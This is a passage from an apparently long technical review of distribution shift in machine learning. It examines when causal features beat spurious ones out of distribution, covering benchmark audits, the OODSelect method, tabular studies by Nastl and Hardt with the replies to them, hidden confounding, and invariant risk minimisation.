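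Teney and colleagues also propose informally that small shifts produce positive trends, larger ones produce unclear or negative trends, and extreme ones leave every model with low OOD accuracy. This order is reasonable if the range of models stays the same, but the satellite experiment shows that a change in training can reverse the trend even when the shift is fixed.

### Weak correlations and noise

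A weak correlation is harder to interpret than a negative one, because random error also produces weak correlations. Suppose the true accuracies lie exactly on a line, but on each axis the measurement error has the same variance as the true accuracies across models and is independent of them. The measured correlation is then only 0.5. Error is more likely to weaken the correlation this much when the models have very similar accuracies.

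On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. This may be partly because images from the same slide or hospital resemble one another, so a large test set contains fewer independent examples than it seems to. When the researchers imitated this similarity on CIFAR-10 by building a test set from altered copies of a few images, OOD accuracies became more variable.

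The form of a corruption can also weaken the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, even without a spurious link to the label. Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 test images. $R^2$ was 0.44 when the noise was independent in every pixel and 0.93 when it was correlated across pixels in the same way as the images.

Hard or mislabelled examples are another possible source of weak correlations. In their work on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 over the whole OOD test set of wildlife camera photographs. The correlation was close to zero for the images that models most often misclassified, and −0.77 for up to 1,000 images selected to make it as low as possible. They used separate groups of models to select the images and to measure the final correlation, so a chance pattern in one group is unlikely to explain the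 result.

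## Do common image and text benchmarks contain shifts that are large enough?

Most common benchmarks probably do not contain large enough shifts when the test set is scored as a whole. Models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too, so relying on spurious correlations does not seem to lower their OOD accuracy much. But many of these test sets contain large groups of examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. As before, figures that do not describe a published experiment come from direct calculation.

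### An audit of the standard benchmarks

Research on domain generalisation relies heavily on two collections of datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled DomainBed, which contains seven datasets. *Wilds* (2020) added datasets whose training and test splits imitate real situations, such as using a tumour detector in a new hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art across all seven DomainBed datasets, even though the rival methods were designed for new domains.

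Salaudeen and colleagues trace this result to the test data. Removing spurious correlations can't improve a method's performance on a benchmark whose shift never makes them harmful. Their 2025 audit of leading datasets found that most show accuracy on the line, which their theorem treats as a sign of misspecification. These include PACS, the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, the satellite images of FMoW and most settings of Spawrious. The exceptions are Colored MNIST, Waterbirds when scored by its worst group, and some splits of Covid-CXR (chest X-rays) and CivilComments (online comments to be classified as toxic or not).

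Domains can look very different without a large change in a spurious correlation. In the usual PACS test, models learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. A sketch usually has a blank background, which gives a model no evidence for the right class or a wrong one. In the normal model with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the all-features classifier matches the causal classifier's accuracy of 84.1% when the spurious feature is always zero, but falls to 69.1% when that feature varies at random.

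Spawrious reverses the link between dog breed and background. Most of its settings may still show a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, because networks pretrained on large photograph collections can recognise the breeds without relying much on the background.

The audit cannot prove that the shifts in these datasets are too small, because models that all rely on a spurious feature to a similar degree also form a line. Colored MNIST allows a firmer conclusion because researchers can remove the colour and train a comparison model on greyscale digits. To do the same with a wildlife photograph, they would first have to decide which parts of the image count as causal.

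### Why a pandemic can serve as a test

Salaudeen and colleagues advise benchmark designers to look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. These are events that change how a spurious feature arises without any action by the researchers.

A hospital might use portable X-ray machines mainly for patients too ill to leave their beds. Pneumonia is common among these patients, so a network trained on the hospital's images would learn to treat signs of a portable machine as evidence of pneumonia. In a pandemic, the staff might have to use portable machines for everyone who could be infectious, including many people with healthy lungs. No hospital would make that change just for a machine learning experiment. The change would make the type of machine a much weaker sign of pneumonia, while fluid in the lungs would mean what it did before.

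A new disease may look different in the lungs, in which case the intervention also shifts the causal features.

Data collected in a hurry can also contain new spurious correlations. In 2021, researchers at the University of Washington trained networks on X-ray data assembled as in published work on detecting Covid-19. The networks did well on held-out images from that dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent new hospital systems. Janizek, one of the researchers, explained that existing remedies fail when the diagnosis and the source of the data are perfectly associated. A network can't learn to separate the two from such data, so pandemic X-rays may be more useful for testing models than for training them.

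### Averages over datasets

Researchers often rank methods by their average accuracy across a benchmark suite. According to the audit, as reported by Stanford HAI, these averages can hide important variation.

A method that ignores spurious features might trail ordinary training by 2 points on each of six misspecified datasets and lead by 9 on a seventh, well-specified one. It would appear slightly worse on average, by 0.4 points, although it wins on the only dataset that tests what it was designed for. If the seventh dataset were Colored MNIST and the lead were the theoretical 65 points, the method would be 7.6 points ahead on average. In both cases the ranking depends mostly on which datasets the suite contains.

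Averages over the domains of a single dataset have the same weakness. A rule that follows colour scores 90%, 80% and 10% in the three usual domains of Colored MNIST. Its median of 80% beats the causal rule's 75%, but its mean of 60% does not.

### Worst-group accuracy

For some benchmarks, researchers divide the test examples into groups by class and spurious feature, and report the lowest group accuracy instead of an average. Waterbirds has four groups, because its two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, each appear against both water and land. A network that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds over land and on landbirds over water. For shifts in the mix of subpopulations, *Wilds* similarly recommends aiming for a model that performs uniformly well on all of them.

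Let group $g$ make up a share $w_g$ of the test data. If a shift changes only these shares, then

$$\text{acc}_Q(f) = \sum_g w_g\,\text{acc}_g(f) \geq \min_g \text{acc}_g(f)$$

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy under the most unfavourable mix of groups, in which every example comes from the worst one. On Colored MNIST, a rule that follows colour scores 0% on digits whose colour conflicts with the label, however rare they are, while the causal rule scores 75% in every group. The causal rule therefore has the higher worst-group accuracy even when colour agrees with the label 99% of the time, which gives the colour rule an overall accuracy of 99%.

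Worst-group accuracy shows whether a model relies on a spurious feature, but not whether the shift it will face is large enough for that reliance to matter. This may be why Waterbirds counts as an exception in the audit when researchers score it by worst-group accuracy. The method also requires someone to know the spurious feature and label it in every test image.

### How OODSelect finds the reversed examples

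In their work on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues look for harmful groups without such labels. Their method, OODSelect, uses only a record of which models classified which examples correctly. It works in five steps:

1. Train many different models on the same ID data and measure the accuracy of each on held-out ID data.
2. Run every model on every OOD example. Record the results in a table with one row per model and one column per example, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong.
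3. Choose a number $S$ of examples to select.
4. Search for the $S$ examples on which OOD accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy across the models.
5. Measure the correlation on those examples again, using models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all in the fourth step. OODSelect instead gives each of the $d$ examples a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

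$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j\Big)^2$$

The accuracies are on the probit scale, and $\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}$ counts each example according to its weight. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among the resulting selections and the remaining 20% for the final measurement.

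The experiments used between 710 and 4,200 trained models per dataset. The image models covered more than 35 architectures, from AlexNet to vision transformers, with different settings and kinds of pretraining. The text models ranged from BERT to a small GPT-2. The chest X-ray models learned to distinguish images with any abnormal finding from those with none. Their training images came from four public collections, and the OOD images came from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. VLCS combines four collections of everyday photographs, one of which served as the OOD domain.

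Salaudeen and colleagues call a correlation negative if it is −0.3 or lower. For each test set, the table gives the largest selection they list as meeting this threshold. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| OOD test set | Models | Correlation, all examples | Share selected | Correlation, selected examples | Rank correlation, selected examples |
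|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 2,804 | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

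Smaller selections often give stronger correlations. For 10,000 selected chest X-rays (14% of the total), the correlation was −0.99, compared with 0.84 for 10,000 chosen at random.

The evidence is weak for PACS and for hospital 5, where the ordinary correlation is negative but the rank correlation is positive. A few models with extreme accuracies probably account for the negative values. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not change their findings, which is true for the chest X-rays and CivilComments but not for these two test sets. They do warn that the PACS selection may be too small or noisy to be informative.

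### Do examples chosen to break a pattern prove anything?

A large enough test set very likely contains a subset that breaks the pattern. For example, suppose two models are tested on 100 images. Only the better model is right on 25, only the worse model is right on 15, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 60, so the better model leads by 10 points. Without 11 of the images that only the better model gets right, the worse model wins by 15 to 14. The ranking therefore reverses on a subset that makes up 89% of the test set, even though only 15 images favour the worse model.

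The shares in the table can overstate the problem in the same way. Images that every model gets right or every model gets wrong do not affect which model does better, so the search can add them to a selection with little effect on the result. The 77% for chest X-rays therefore does not mean that models with better ID performance do worse on 77% of patients.

The negative correlations could also be due to chance, since the search for hospital 4 could choose among 129,838 images using fewer than 600 models. The negative correlation recurred in the held-out models in most cases but not all. A selection of 2,500 images from hospital 4 gave a correlation of 0.07, while selections of 1,000 and 5,000 gave −0.91 and −0.99.

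Held-out models may still resemble the ones used in the search, for instance if both groups contain versions of the same architecture. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each architecture family, such as the ResNets, in only one group. The correlation for the chest X-rays stayed negative but became weaker, perhaps because different architectures rely on partly different spurious features.

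A pattern that recurs in new models can have causes other than a spurious correlation, such as wrong labels. In a task with two classes, a model agrees with a wrong label only when it makes a mistake, so models that are right 80% and 90% of the time would score 20% and 10% on mislabelled images. A search for reversed examples would therefore pick out mislabelled images, and the reversal would recur in every new set of models.

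The correlation is usually near zero on the examples that models misclassify most often, which Salaudeen and colleagues take as a sign that general difficulty is not the cause. This comparison is less informative for small selections, because if every model fails on every selected example, their accuracies are all the same and cannot correlate with anything. That probably explains the many values of exactly zero. For the 7,500 most often misclassified chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.44.

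Another experiment makes wrong labels a less likely explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which can classify images from a written description of each class without training on the dataset. Models with higher ID accuracy also did better on the selected examples, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If most of the selected labels were wrong, better vision-language models should have scored lower too. Salaudeen and colleagues do not conclude that these models are robust, because the ID and OOD images may be equally new to them or equally familiar from their training data.

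### What the selected examples have in common

A group of examples is more useful if someone can describe it. In Terra Incognita, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs. The images left out were more like the training data, such as bobcats centred in the frame in daylight, so daylight may be one of the spurious features.

The chest X-rays come with medical and demographic records. Salaudeen and colleagues first compared the labels, since a selection could produce a reversal just by favouring one class. The share of images without any finding was almost the same in the selection (39%) as in the full test set (38%), so favouring one class does not explain the reversal. The share with a finding in the category "Pleural Other" was 68%, compared with 61% in the full set. The selection also differed significantly in sex, race and the presence of support devices,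 which include tubes like the one in the pneumothorax example. With tens of thousands of images, even small differences are statistically significant, and none of them proves that the networks use the feature.

For datasets without such records, Salaudeen and colleagues measured how much selections of different sizes overlap. OODSelect makes each selection separately, so a smaller one need not be part of a larger one, yet the selections overlapped more than random ones would. This is evidence that the search finds similar examples each time, but it does not show that the examples share a recognisable property, because the search would also select unrelated labelling errors repeatedly.

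Salaudeen and colleagues also had AI models describe what set the selected images apart. "Frost" and "motion blur" are plausible descriptions for wildlife camera images, but "extreme weather conditions" is a strange one for the PACS sketches. They judge the method inconsistent. Some features that networks use may be impossible to describe in words.

How unusual an image looks is also a poor guide to whether a shift is large enough. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the OOD images farthest from the training images, as measured by the image model CLIP, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy often remained positive. This fits the distinction between covariate shift and concept shift, since an image can look unfamiliar while all its features still predict the right class.

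None of these checks includes a model that ignores the suspected spurious feature, such as a network trained on X-rays with the tubes masked out, so they can't show whether a causal predictor would win on the selected examples. The selections are still useful in practice. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* points out that a hospital that knows where its model performs poorly can use that information to improve it.

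### How an average hides a reversal

Salaudeen and colleagues respond to the objection that a correlation is not spurious if it helps on the test set as a whole. They argue that some harmful correlations, such as those between gender and occupation, exist almost everywhere, so they appear in both the training and the test data. A model that uses them does better on average but worse for people who do not fit the pattern.

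A small example shows how the two views depend on the mix of typical and atypical images. The background suggests the right class in typical images and the wrong class in atypical ones. Atypical images make up 10% of the training distribution and 30% of the OOD test set. Three models rely on the background to different degrees, and a causal model does not use it.

| Reliance on the background | Typical images | Atypical images | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
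|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (causal) | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Slight | 70% | 60% | 69% | 67% |
| Moderate | 80% | 50% | 77% | 71% |
| Heavy | 90% | 40% | 85% | 75% |

The share of atypical images has tripled, and the model that relies heavily on the background has lost 10 points of accuracy. It still has the highest OOD accuracy, and the four models rank in the same order in both domains. On the atypical images alone, the ranking is reversed, and the causal model leads by 25 points.

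In this example, all four models score 65% when the atypical share is 50%, which is the break-even shift. At 60%, the causal model still scores 65%, while the others fall to 64%, 62% and 60%.

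## Why did causal features lose on sixteen tabular datasets?

In a table of survey answers or hospital records, every feature has a name, so researchers can use medical and social research to decide which features are causes. They can then directly compare predictors that use only causal features with predictors that use all features, which is hard with images. Nastl and Hardt presented such a comparison across sixteen tasks at NeurIPS in December 2024. They found no task in which causal features gave better accuracy than all features, in or out of distribution.

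The most likely reason is that many non-causal features stayed useful in the test domains, while the causal feature sets lacked important causes. Hidden confounding may also have contributed, but the evidence for it is less direct.

### How Nastl and Hardt sorted the features

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular datasets with natural shifts. The other two use US surveys of medical spending and household income. Each task is a yes/no prediction about a matter such as health, employment, education, benefits or voting. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a doctor, and then defined these sets:

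- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly influences the target, and an influence in the other direction is hard to argue.
- **Arguably causal:** all the causal features, plus those that the target may also influence and those with a plausible but uncertain effect.
- **Anti-causal:** the target almost certainly influences the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.
- **All:** every feature, including those with no obvious causal link to the target.

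In the diabetes task, models learn from white respondents to a US health survey and make predictions for respondents of other races. Only four of the 25 features count as causal: education, sex, marital status and whether the person has smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Another 13 are arguably causal, including body mass index, income, diet and exercise. Body mass index is in this group because obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. Six features are anti-causal, including high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and health insurance, which people have more reason to buy if they face the cost of diabetes treatment. The remaining two are the state and the survey year.

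The strict causal set therefore leaves out body weight, a major cause of type 2 diabetes. In the income task, it contains only age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours are classed as "arguably causal" because income can influence them too. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that, by being cautious, they may have excluded direct causes of the target.

### How they trained and tested the models

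The models included gradient-boosted decision trees such as XGBoost, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for robustness or domain generalisation. Eight tasks had enough training domains for methods that look for invariant relationships. Nastl and Hardt tried 50 settings of each method on each feature set and chose the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and 468,000 more for additional tests.

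For each feature set, they then kept the models that no other model beat on both ID and OOD accuracy. This step uses the test results, so the best OOD accuracies are probably slightly too high, but the procedure was the same for every feature set.

### The results

Nastl and Hardt show their accuracies as plots, but Reddy and colleagues give exact figures for some of the same tasks. The table below compares Reddy and colleagues' figures for a tuned neural network with the accuracy of a model that always predicts the more common answer in the training data. For diabetes, the constant model's accuracies are approximate, read from Nastl and Hardt's plots.

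| Task | Test domain | Constant answer, ID → OOD | Drop | Neural network, ID → OOD | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | New England | 67.9% → 60.2% | 7.7 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 1.5 |
| Food stamps | East South Central states | 80.9% → 78.0% | 2.9 | 84.7% → 82.0% | 2.7 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 96.6% → 94.8% | 1.8 | 97.3% → 96.0% | 1.2 |
| Diabetes | Respondents who are not white | about 87.2% → 82.5% | 4.7 | 87.7% → 83.2% | 4.4 |

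In seven of the sixteen tasks, models with causal features often did little more than predict the same label every time. In the diabetes task, all the feature sets had ID accuracies between about 87.2% and 87.8%, and OOD accuracies between about 82.5% and 83.5%. The feature sets differed more in the income task, where plotted OOD accuracies ranged from about 60% to just over 80% and using all features gave the highest accuracy.

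Reddy and colleagues also report averages for each feature set over eight of the tasks:

| Model | Causal, ID → OOD | Arguably causal, ID → OOD | All, ID → OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2% → 69.9% | 84.8% → 76.7% | 85.2% → 77.0% |
| Neural network | 80.5% → 69.7% | 81.9% → 73.8% | 83.6% → 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.9% → 69.6% | 83.8% → 73.5% | 78.4% → 72.3% |

The strict causal set has the lowest OOD accuracy in every row, but the arguably causal set nearly matches all features with XGBoost and slightly beats them with the other two methods. These accuracies are averages over five random settings, not results from tuned models. Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, even has lower ID accuracy with all features than with a subset of them, suggesting poor training. The arguably causal set's small wins are therefore weak evidence against Nastl and Hardt's finding.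 But the averages do suggest that much of the strict set's deficit comes from the causes it omits.

The drops in accuracy are harder to reconcile with causal theory than the ranking is. A small shift could easily leave the all-features predictor ahead, but one would still expect its accuracy to fall by more than the causal predictor's. Instead, it fell by significantly less in seven tasks. The causal predictor had the smaller drop in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because it gave the same answer for every patient.

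In the income task, about 32% of people in the training regions earn at least $56,000, compared with 40% in New England. Differences in age, sex, race and birthplace are unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the strict causal set probably lacks a cause that differs between regions, such as education.

### Why effects of the target helped

Five tasks (income, unemployment, diabetes, hypertension and poverty) had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features did no better in distribution than always predicting the same value, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out of distribution. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved out-of-distribution performance in all five tasks.

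A feature can be useless alone but helpful in combination, because it affects accuracy only when it changes a prediction. Suppose 13% of people have diabetes, and high blood pressure triples the odds. A person with high blood pressure then has a 31% chance of diabetes, so the best guess is still "no". If a second, independent clue also triples the odds, a person with both has a 57% chance, and the best guess becomes "yes".

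The same arithmetic makes it hard for a small set of causal features to beat the constant answer. Nastl and Hardt therefore repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, and reached the same conclusions.

When causal features are weak, the shift must also be larger for the causal predictor to win, as in the normal model. If the causes predict almost nothing, the causal predictor is therefore unlikely to win unless the other features lose nearly all their predictive value or become misleading.

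### What Nastl and Hardt conclude

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory" because ordinary tabular data are unlikely to meet its assumptions, such as a complete set of direct causes and an unchanged mechanism for the target. They add that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. Smaller classes, for instance, may improve results in Tennessee but help much less in California.

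They say it is up to supporters of causal methods to provide real datasets on which those methods win, and they name two promising candidates. The first is data on pneumonia deaths. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A model trained on these records could wrongly classify asthma patients as safe to treat at home. The second comes from a hospital that changed its computer system in 2008. Models trained on the raw records became much less accurate after the change, but models that grouped the measurements into clinical concepts lost little accuracy.

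Nastl and Hardt also offer a simple explanation for why models using all features did well. If the domains differ only by covariate shift, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all of them, and a flexible model with plenty of data can come close to it. This explanation does not extend to concept shift.

### The reply: the causal features shifted most

Nastl and Hardt computed the concept shift of individual features after choosing their feature sets, and charted it in their appendix. Machlanski and colleagues examined these charts for income, public health coverage and voting, the tasks where the gaps between causal and all-features predictors were largest. Birthplace and race have large concept shifts in the income task although both count as causal, as do age, cognitive difficulty and vision difficulty in the public coverage task. Many of the non-causal features in the three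 tasks barely shift.

Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the causal labels are wrong or there are unmeasured confounders. They also argue that the all-features predictor won because it could use non-causal features that stayed stable. If so, the spurious relations never changed enough for the causal predictor to win. This fits the result for the normal model in which both causal and spurious features shift, where the causal predictor wins only if the spurious features weaken much more than the causal ones.

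The charts are weaker evidence about the labels than this suggests. They show each feature's relation to the target separately, whereas the theory implies only that the target's relation to the full set of direct causes is stable. An indirect cause can be correctly labelled and still have a relation to the target that shifts a great deal. For example, suppose that 60% of people with a degree and 20% of those without one have a high income, regardless of region or birthplace. If 25% of people with a certain birthplace have degrees in one region and 75% do in another, then 30% of them have a high income in the first region and 50% in the second. The effect of a degree is the same in both regions, and a model that included education would account for the difference.

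In the public coverage task, models learn from people without a disability and make predictions for people with one. The census counts people as disabled if they report any of several difficulties, including cognitive and vision difficulties, so nobody in the training data reports either of these two, and the models cannot learn how they relate to coverage. The apparent concept shift in these two features may result from how the benchmark divides the data rather than from a wrong label or a confounder.

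The size of a concept shift is also hard to interpret in these charts. The appendix gives a total of 0.04 for the hypertension task, yet the scale for its individual features reaches 60,000. For unemployment, the total is over 13 million, but the scale for individual features stops at 100. These numbers may help rank features within a task, but they do not show how close any feature came to its break-even shift.

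### Do the original checks answer the reply?

Nastl and Hardt expected to have mislabeled some features and tested whether a single mistake could change their conclusion. They removed each feature from the causal set in turn and added single features to the arguably causal set. With one exception, no reduced causal set had better OOD accuracy than the full feature set. These tests do not address the possibility that several labels are wrong at once.

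In a more relevant check, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random subsets of the features for each of 14 tasks, ignoring the causal labels, and trained four kinds of model on them. If wrong labels were the only reason causal features lost, some other subset should have beaten the full set. Only a few subsets did so significantly, all in one task.

However, the search tried only 500 of the roughly 8.4 million subsets of the income task's 23 features. If each subset was equally likely to be drawn, about 16 of the 500 omitted any given group of five features, and only about two omitted all eight features outside the arguably causal set. A random subset also omits about half of the useful features, which could hide the benefit of removing a harmful one.

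The best evidence comes from a third check, in which Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal and anti-causal features from the full set one at a time. In the income task, OOD accuracy fell significantly when they removed marital status, survey year, employer health insurance, Medicare or the person's relationship to the head of the household. In the voting task, it fell significantly when they removed some of the opinions on political issues. These features still improved predictions in the test domain, so their relation to the target had not changed enough to make them harmful. This result supports the main conclusion of Machlanski and colleagues without relying on the concept-shift charts. The check does not cover groups of features, which could do harm together even if removing any one of them makes little difference.

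The exception in all these checks is the task of predicting whether a student using an online learning tool will answer a question correctly on the first attempt. Models did better in new schools without the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding, even though it is one of the clearest causes in the study. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools, so the models may have had too few examples of some skills to learn their effects.

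Nastl and Hardt probably mislabel a feature in the same task. They count the number of attempts at a question as a cause of getting it right the first time. But a student who succeeds at once has little reason to try again, so the number of attempts is at least partly an effect.

### Does judging features by their stability make the theory untestable?

Machlanski and colleagues object that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether features were stable before calling them causal. But if a feature counts as causal only when its relation to the target stays the same in the test domain, no dataset could show that causal features generalise badly, because any feature that did so would not count as causal.

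Researchers can avoid this circularity by checking stability in the training domains only. They would fix the list of features, then test it in a domain that played no part in the choice, where the theory's prediction could fail.

Nastl and Hardt ran part of such a test using invariant causal prediction, a method from Peters and colleagues that searches for sets of features whose relation to the target is the same in every training domain. Six tasks were suitable for it. The method rejected every set in four of them (income, food stamps, college completion and hospital readmission) and found no causal predictors in the voting task. In the unemployment task, it chose the person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the last week. Nastl and Hardt regard the first as non-causal and the second as an effect of unemployment.

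If no set of recorded features is stable, better labels cannot produce the predictor that the theory describes. But rejecting every set does not prove that none is stable. The income test used 121,154 people, enough to detect differences too small to matter for prediction, and the method can also reject a stable set if it assumes the wrong form for the relationship between the features and the outcome.

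Some evidence also suggests that the labels are related to stability. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) tested a method that builds a classifier from simple rules and prefers rules that are stable across domains. The method selected more of the features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal than random choice would on four of six datasets, while an ordinary version did so on two. With so few datasets, this could be chance, but it counts against the idea that the labels are mostly wrong.

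### Hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of models using all features to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between domains. Age is probably one such confounder in the diabetes task, where none of the 25 features records it. Older people are more likely to have diabetes, and age also affects marital status and smoking history, two of the four causal features. White Americans are older on average than other Americans, so the relation between marital status and diabetes could differ between these groups, as the relation between exposure and severity did between towns with different average ages. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease are also more common in older people, so they can serve as proxies for age.

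Reddy and colleagues simulate this situation with a hidden confounder $U$, an observed cause $X$, and up to 20 proxies $P_i$:

$$X = 0.3U + \varepsilon_X, \qquad P_i = 0.1U + \varepsilon_i, \qquad Y = X - 2U + \varepsilon_Y$$

The mean of $U$ is −2 or 2 in the training domains and 0 or 4 in the test domains. The prediction error fell as they added proxies. If $U$ has variance 1 within each domain and so do the noise terms, direct calculation gives these risks in the domain with mean 4:

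| Predictor | Risk |
|---|---|
| True causal coefficient of $X$ | 69 |
| Least squares on $X$ | 37.6 |
| Least squares on $X$ and 20 proxies | 17.2 |

Least squares on $X$ alone gives a coefficient of about −1.07, although the true effect is 1. The fitted coefficient still predicts better than the true one when the confounder shifts, as in the two-gene example. If this explanation is right, a larger shift can increase the advantage of the all-features predictor.

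The simulation shows that hidden confounding could produce Nastl and Hardt's result, but it does not show that it did. To look for hidden confounding in real data, Reddy and colleagues measured shifts in eight of the tasks using mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If $E$ is the domain, $I(Y;E)$ measures how much the target's distribution differs between domains, and $I(Y;E \mid X)$ measures concept shift. They found every kind of shift in every task and took this as a sign of hidden confounding.

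Their estimates of concept shift cannot be right. Seven of the eight are between 1.88 and 2.13, but nothing can reveal more than 1 bit about a yes/no target. The measures must also satisfy

$$I(Y;E \mid X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E \mid Y) - I(X;E)$$

For the income task, the three estimates on the right give 0.075 + 0.168 − 0.147 = 0.096, but the reported concept shift is 2.059. Even accurate estimates would not identify the cause of concept shift, because a difference in food stamp rules between two states produces it without any hidden confounder.

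An argument in the general theory also fails in a simple case. Reddy and colleagues argue that when a hidden confounder affects both the features and the target, the terms for the different shifts cancel out, so the features would contain as much information about the target in the pooled data as they do within each domain. But suppose the confounder is 0 in one domain and 1 in the other, and a feature and the target both almost always equal it. The feature then gives nearly 1 bit of information about the target in the pooled data but almost none within either domain, where both variables hardly vary.

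In their experiments, larger feature sets did tend to provide more information about the target within each domain. With XGBoost, this happened in 89% of comparisons. But extra features usually add information with or without a confounder, so this result does not distinguish their explanation from the others.

### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Too small a shift, wrong labels and hidden confounding can all be present in the same task. Each explanation predicts different results in experiments that researchers could run on these or similar datasets.

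Researchers could test whether the shift was too small by taking a weighted average of the causal and all-features predictions and finding the weights that minimize squared error on labelled data from the test domain. The causal predictor wins when the best weight on the all-features predictor is below one half. A weight near 1 would mean that the shift was far too small, while 0.6 would mean that it was close to break-even. Repeating this for many pairs of states or years would show whether the weight falls as the domains become less alike. If it stayed near 1 even for very different domains, the size of the shift would be a poor explanation for the causal predictor's losses.

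If the causal features lost because some features were wrongly labeled as causal or non-causal, a corrected list should win. Researchers could choose that list using expert knowledge and stability across several training domains, then test it once in a new domain. If it beat both the original causal set and the full set of features, mislabeling would explain the loss. If it beat only the original causal set, correcting the labels would have improved the causal predictor, but the predictor using all features would still have won.

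The most direct test for hidden confounding is to measure the suspected confounder. The survey behind the diabetes task records age groups, which the hypertension task uses. Adding age to every feature set should make the causal predictor more stable and make blood pressure and cholesterol less useful as proxies for age. Researchers could likewise add each state's eligibility rules to the food stamp task. If the causal predictor remained just as unstable, age and eligibility rules would not explain the instability, though some other unmeasured variable still could.

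## Do methods that learn invariant predictors win once the shift is large?

Methods that try to learn invariant predictors do not reliably win once the shift is large. An invariant predictor's output has the same relation to the target in every training domain. In published tests, these methods have beaten ordinary training mainly after a spurious correlation reversed, and even then they usually did much worse than a model that never had the spurious feature. The break-even shifts calculated earlier assume a perfect causal predictor, but one learned from finite data makes additional errors. Figures that do not describe a published experiment come from direct calculation.

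### What estimation error does to the break-even shift

In the regression model with one cause and one effect, the causal predictor wins once the mean square of the shift exceeds $s + t$. Suppose that learning from limited data adds $\epsilon$ more to the causal predictor's risk than to the all-features predictor's. The break-even shift becomes

$$d^* = (s + t) + \epsilon\left(\frac{s+t}{s}\right)^2$$

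With $s = t = 1$, an extra risk of 0.25 raises the break-even mean square from 2 to 3.

A learned predictor may also keep some of its weight on the effect. This lets it win at a smaller shift, whereas lost accuracy on the causal features delays the win. If it keeps a fifth of the all-features predictor's correction, it wins from a mean square of 1.33, because a small correction is still useful under a mild shift.

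Colored MNIST illustrates this. Arjovsky and colleagues compared an ordinary network, a network trained with their own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), and an ordinary network that saw only greyscale digits:

| Network | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Greyscale | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The accuracy of a fixed classifier changes linearly with the share of images in which colour agrees with the label, so these figures give the break-even point. IRM overtakes ordinary training at about 66% agreement, compared with 75% for the ideal rules. Agreement therefore has to fall 19 points from the training average of 85% before IRM wins, instead of 10. This estimate is slightly pessimistic about IRM. The ordinary network had probably memorised some training labels, because no rule can score 87.4% on new images with this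 mix of colours. Replacing 87.4% with 85% moves the break-even point to 68%.

IRM barely used colour, since its accuracy differed by only four points between the training and test domains. Its break-even point is lower than the ideal one mostly because it classified about 70% of images correctly rather than 75%.

### Differences among the training domains are a separate matter

Even when the shift from training to test is large enough for a causal predictor to win, whether a method can find that predictor depends on how the training domains differ. On Colored MNIST, the agreement between colour and label falls by 75 points from the pooled training data to the test, but differs by only 10 points between the two training domains. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training domains, the test would be just as hard for ordinary training, but the training data would contain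 no sign that colour is less stable than shape.

Conversely, if the training domains differ greatly and the test domain resembles their average, a method can correctly identify colour as unstable, discard it and perform worse than ordinary training.

The average strength of the spurious correlation also matters, because it determines how much ordinary training relies on the spurious feature. Experiments that make the training domains more different often also lower this average, so it is hard to tell which change improved the results.

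### How invariant risk minimisation works

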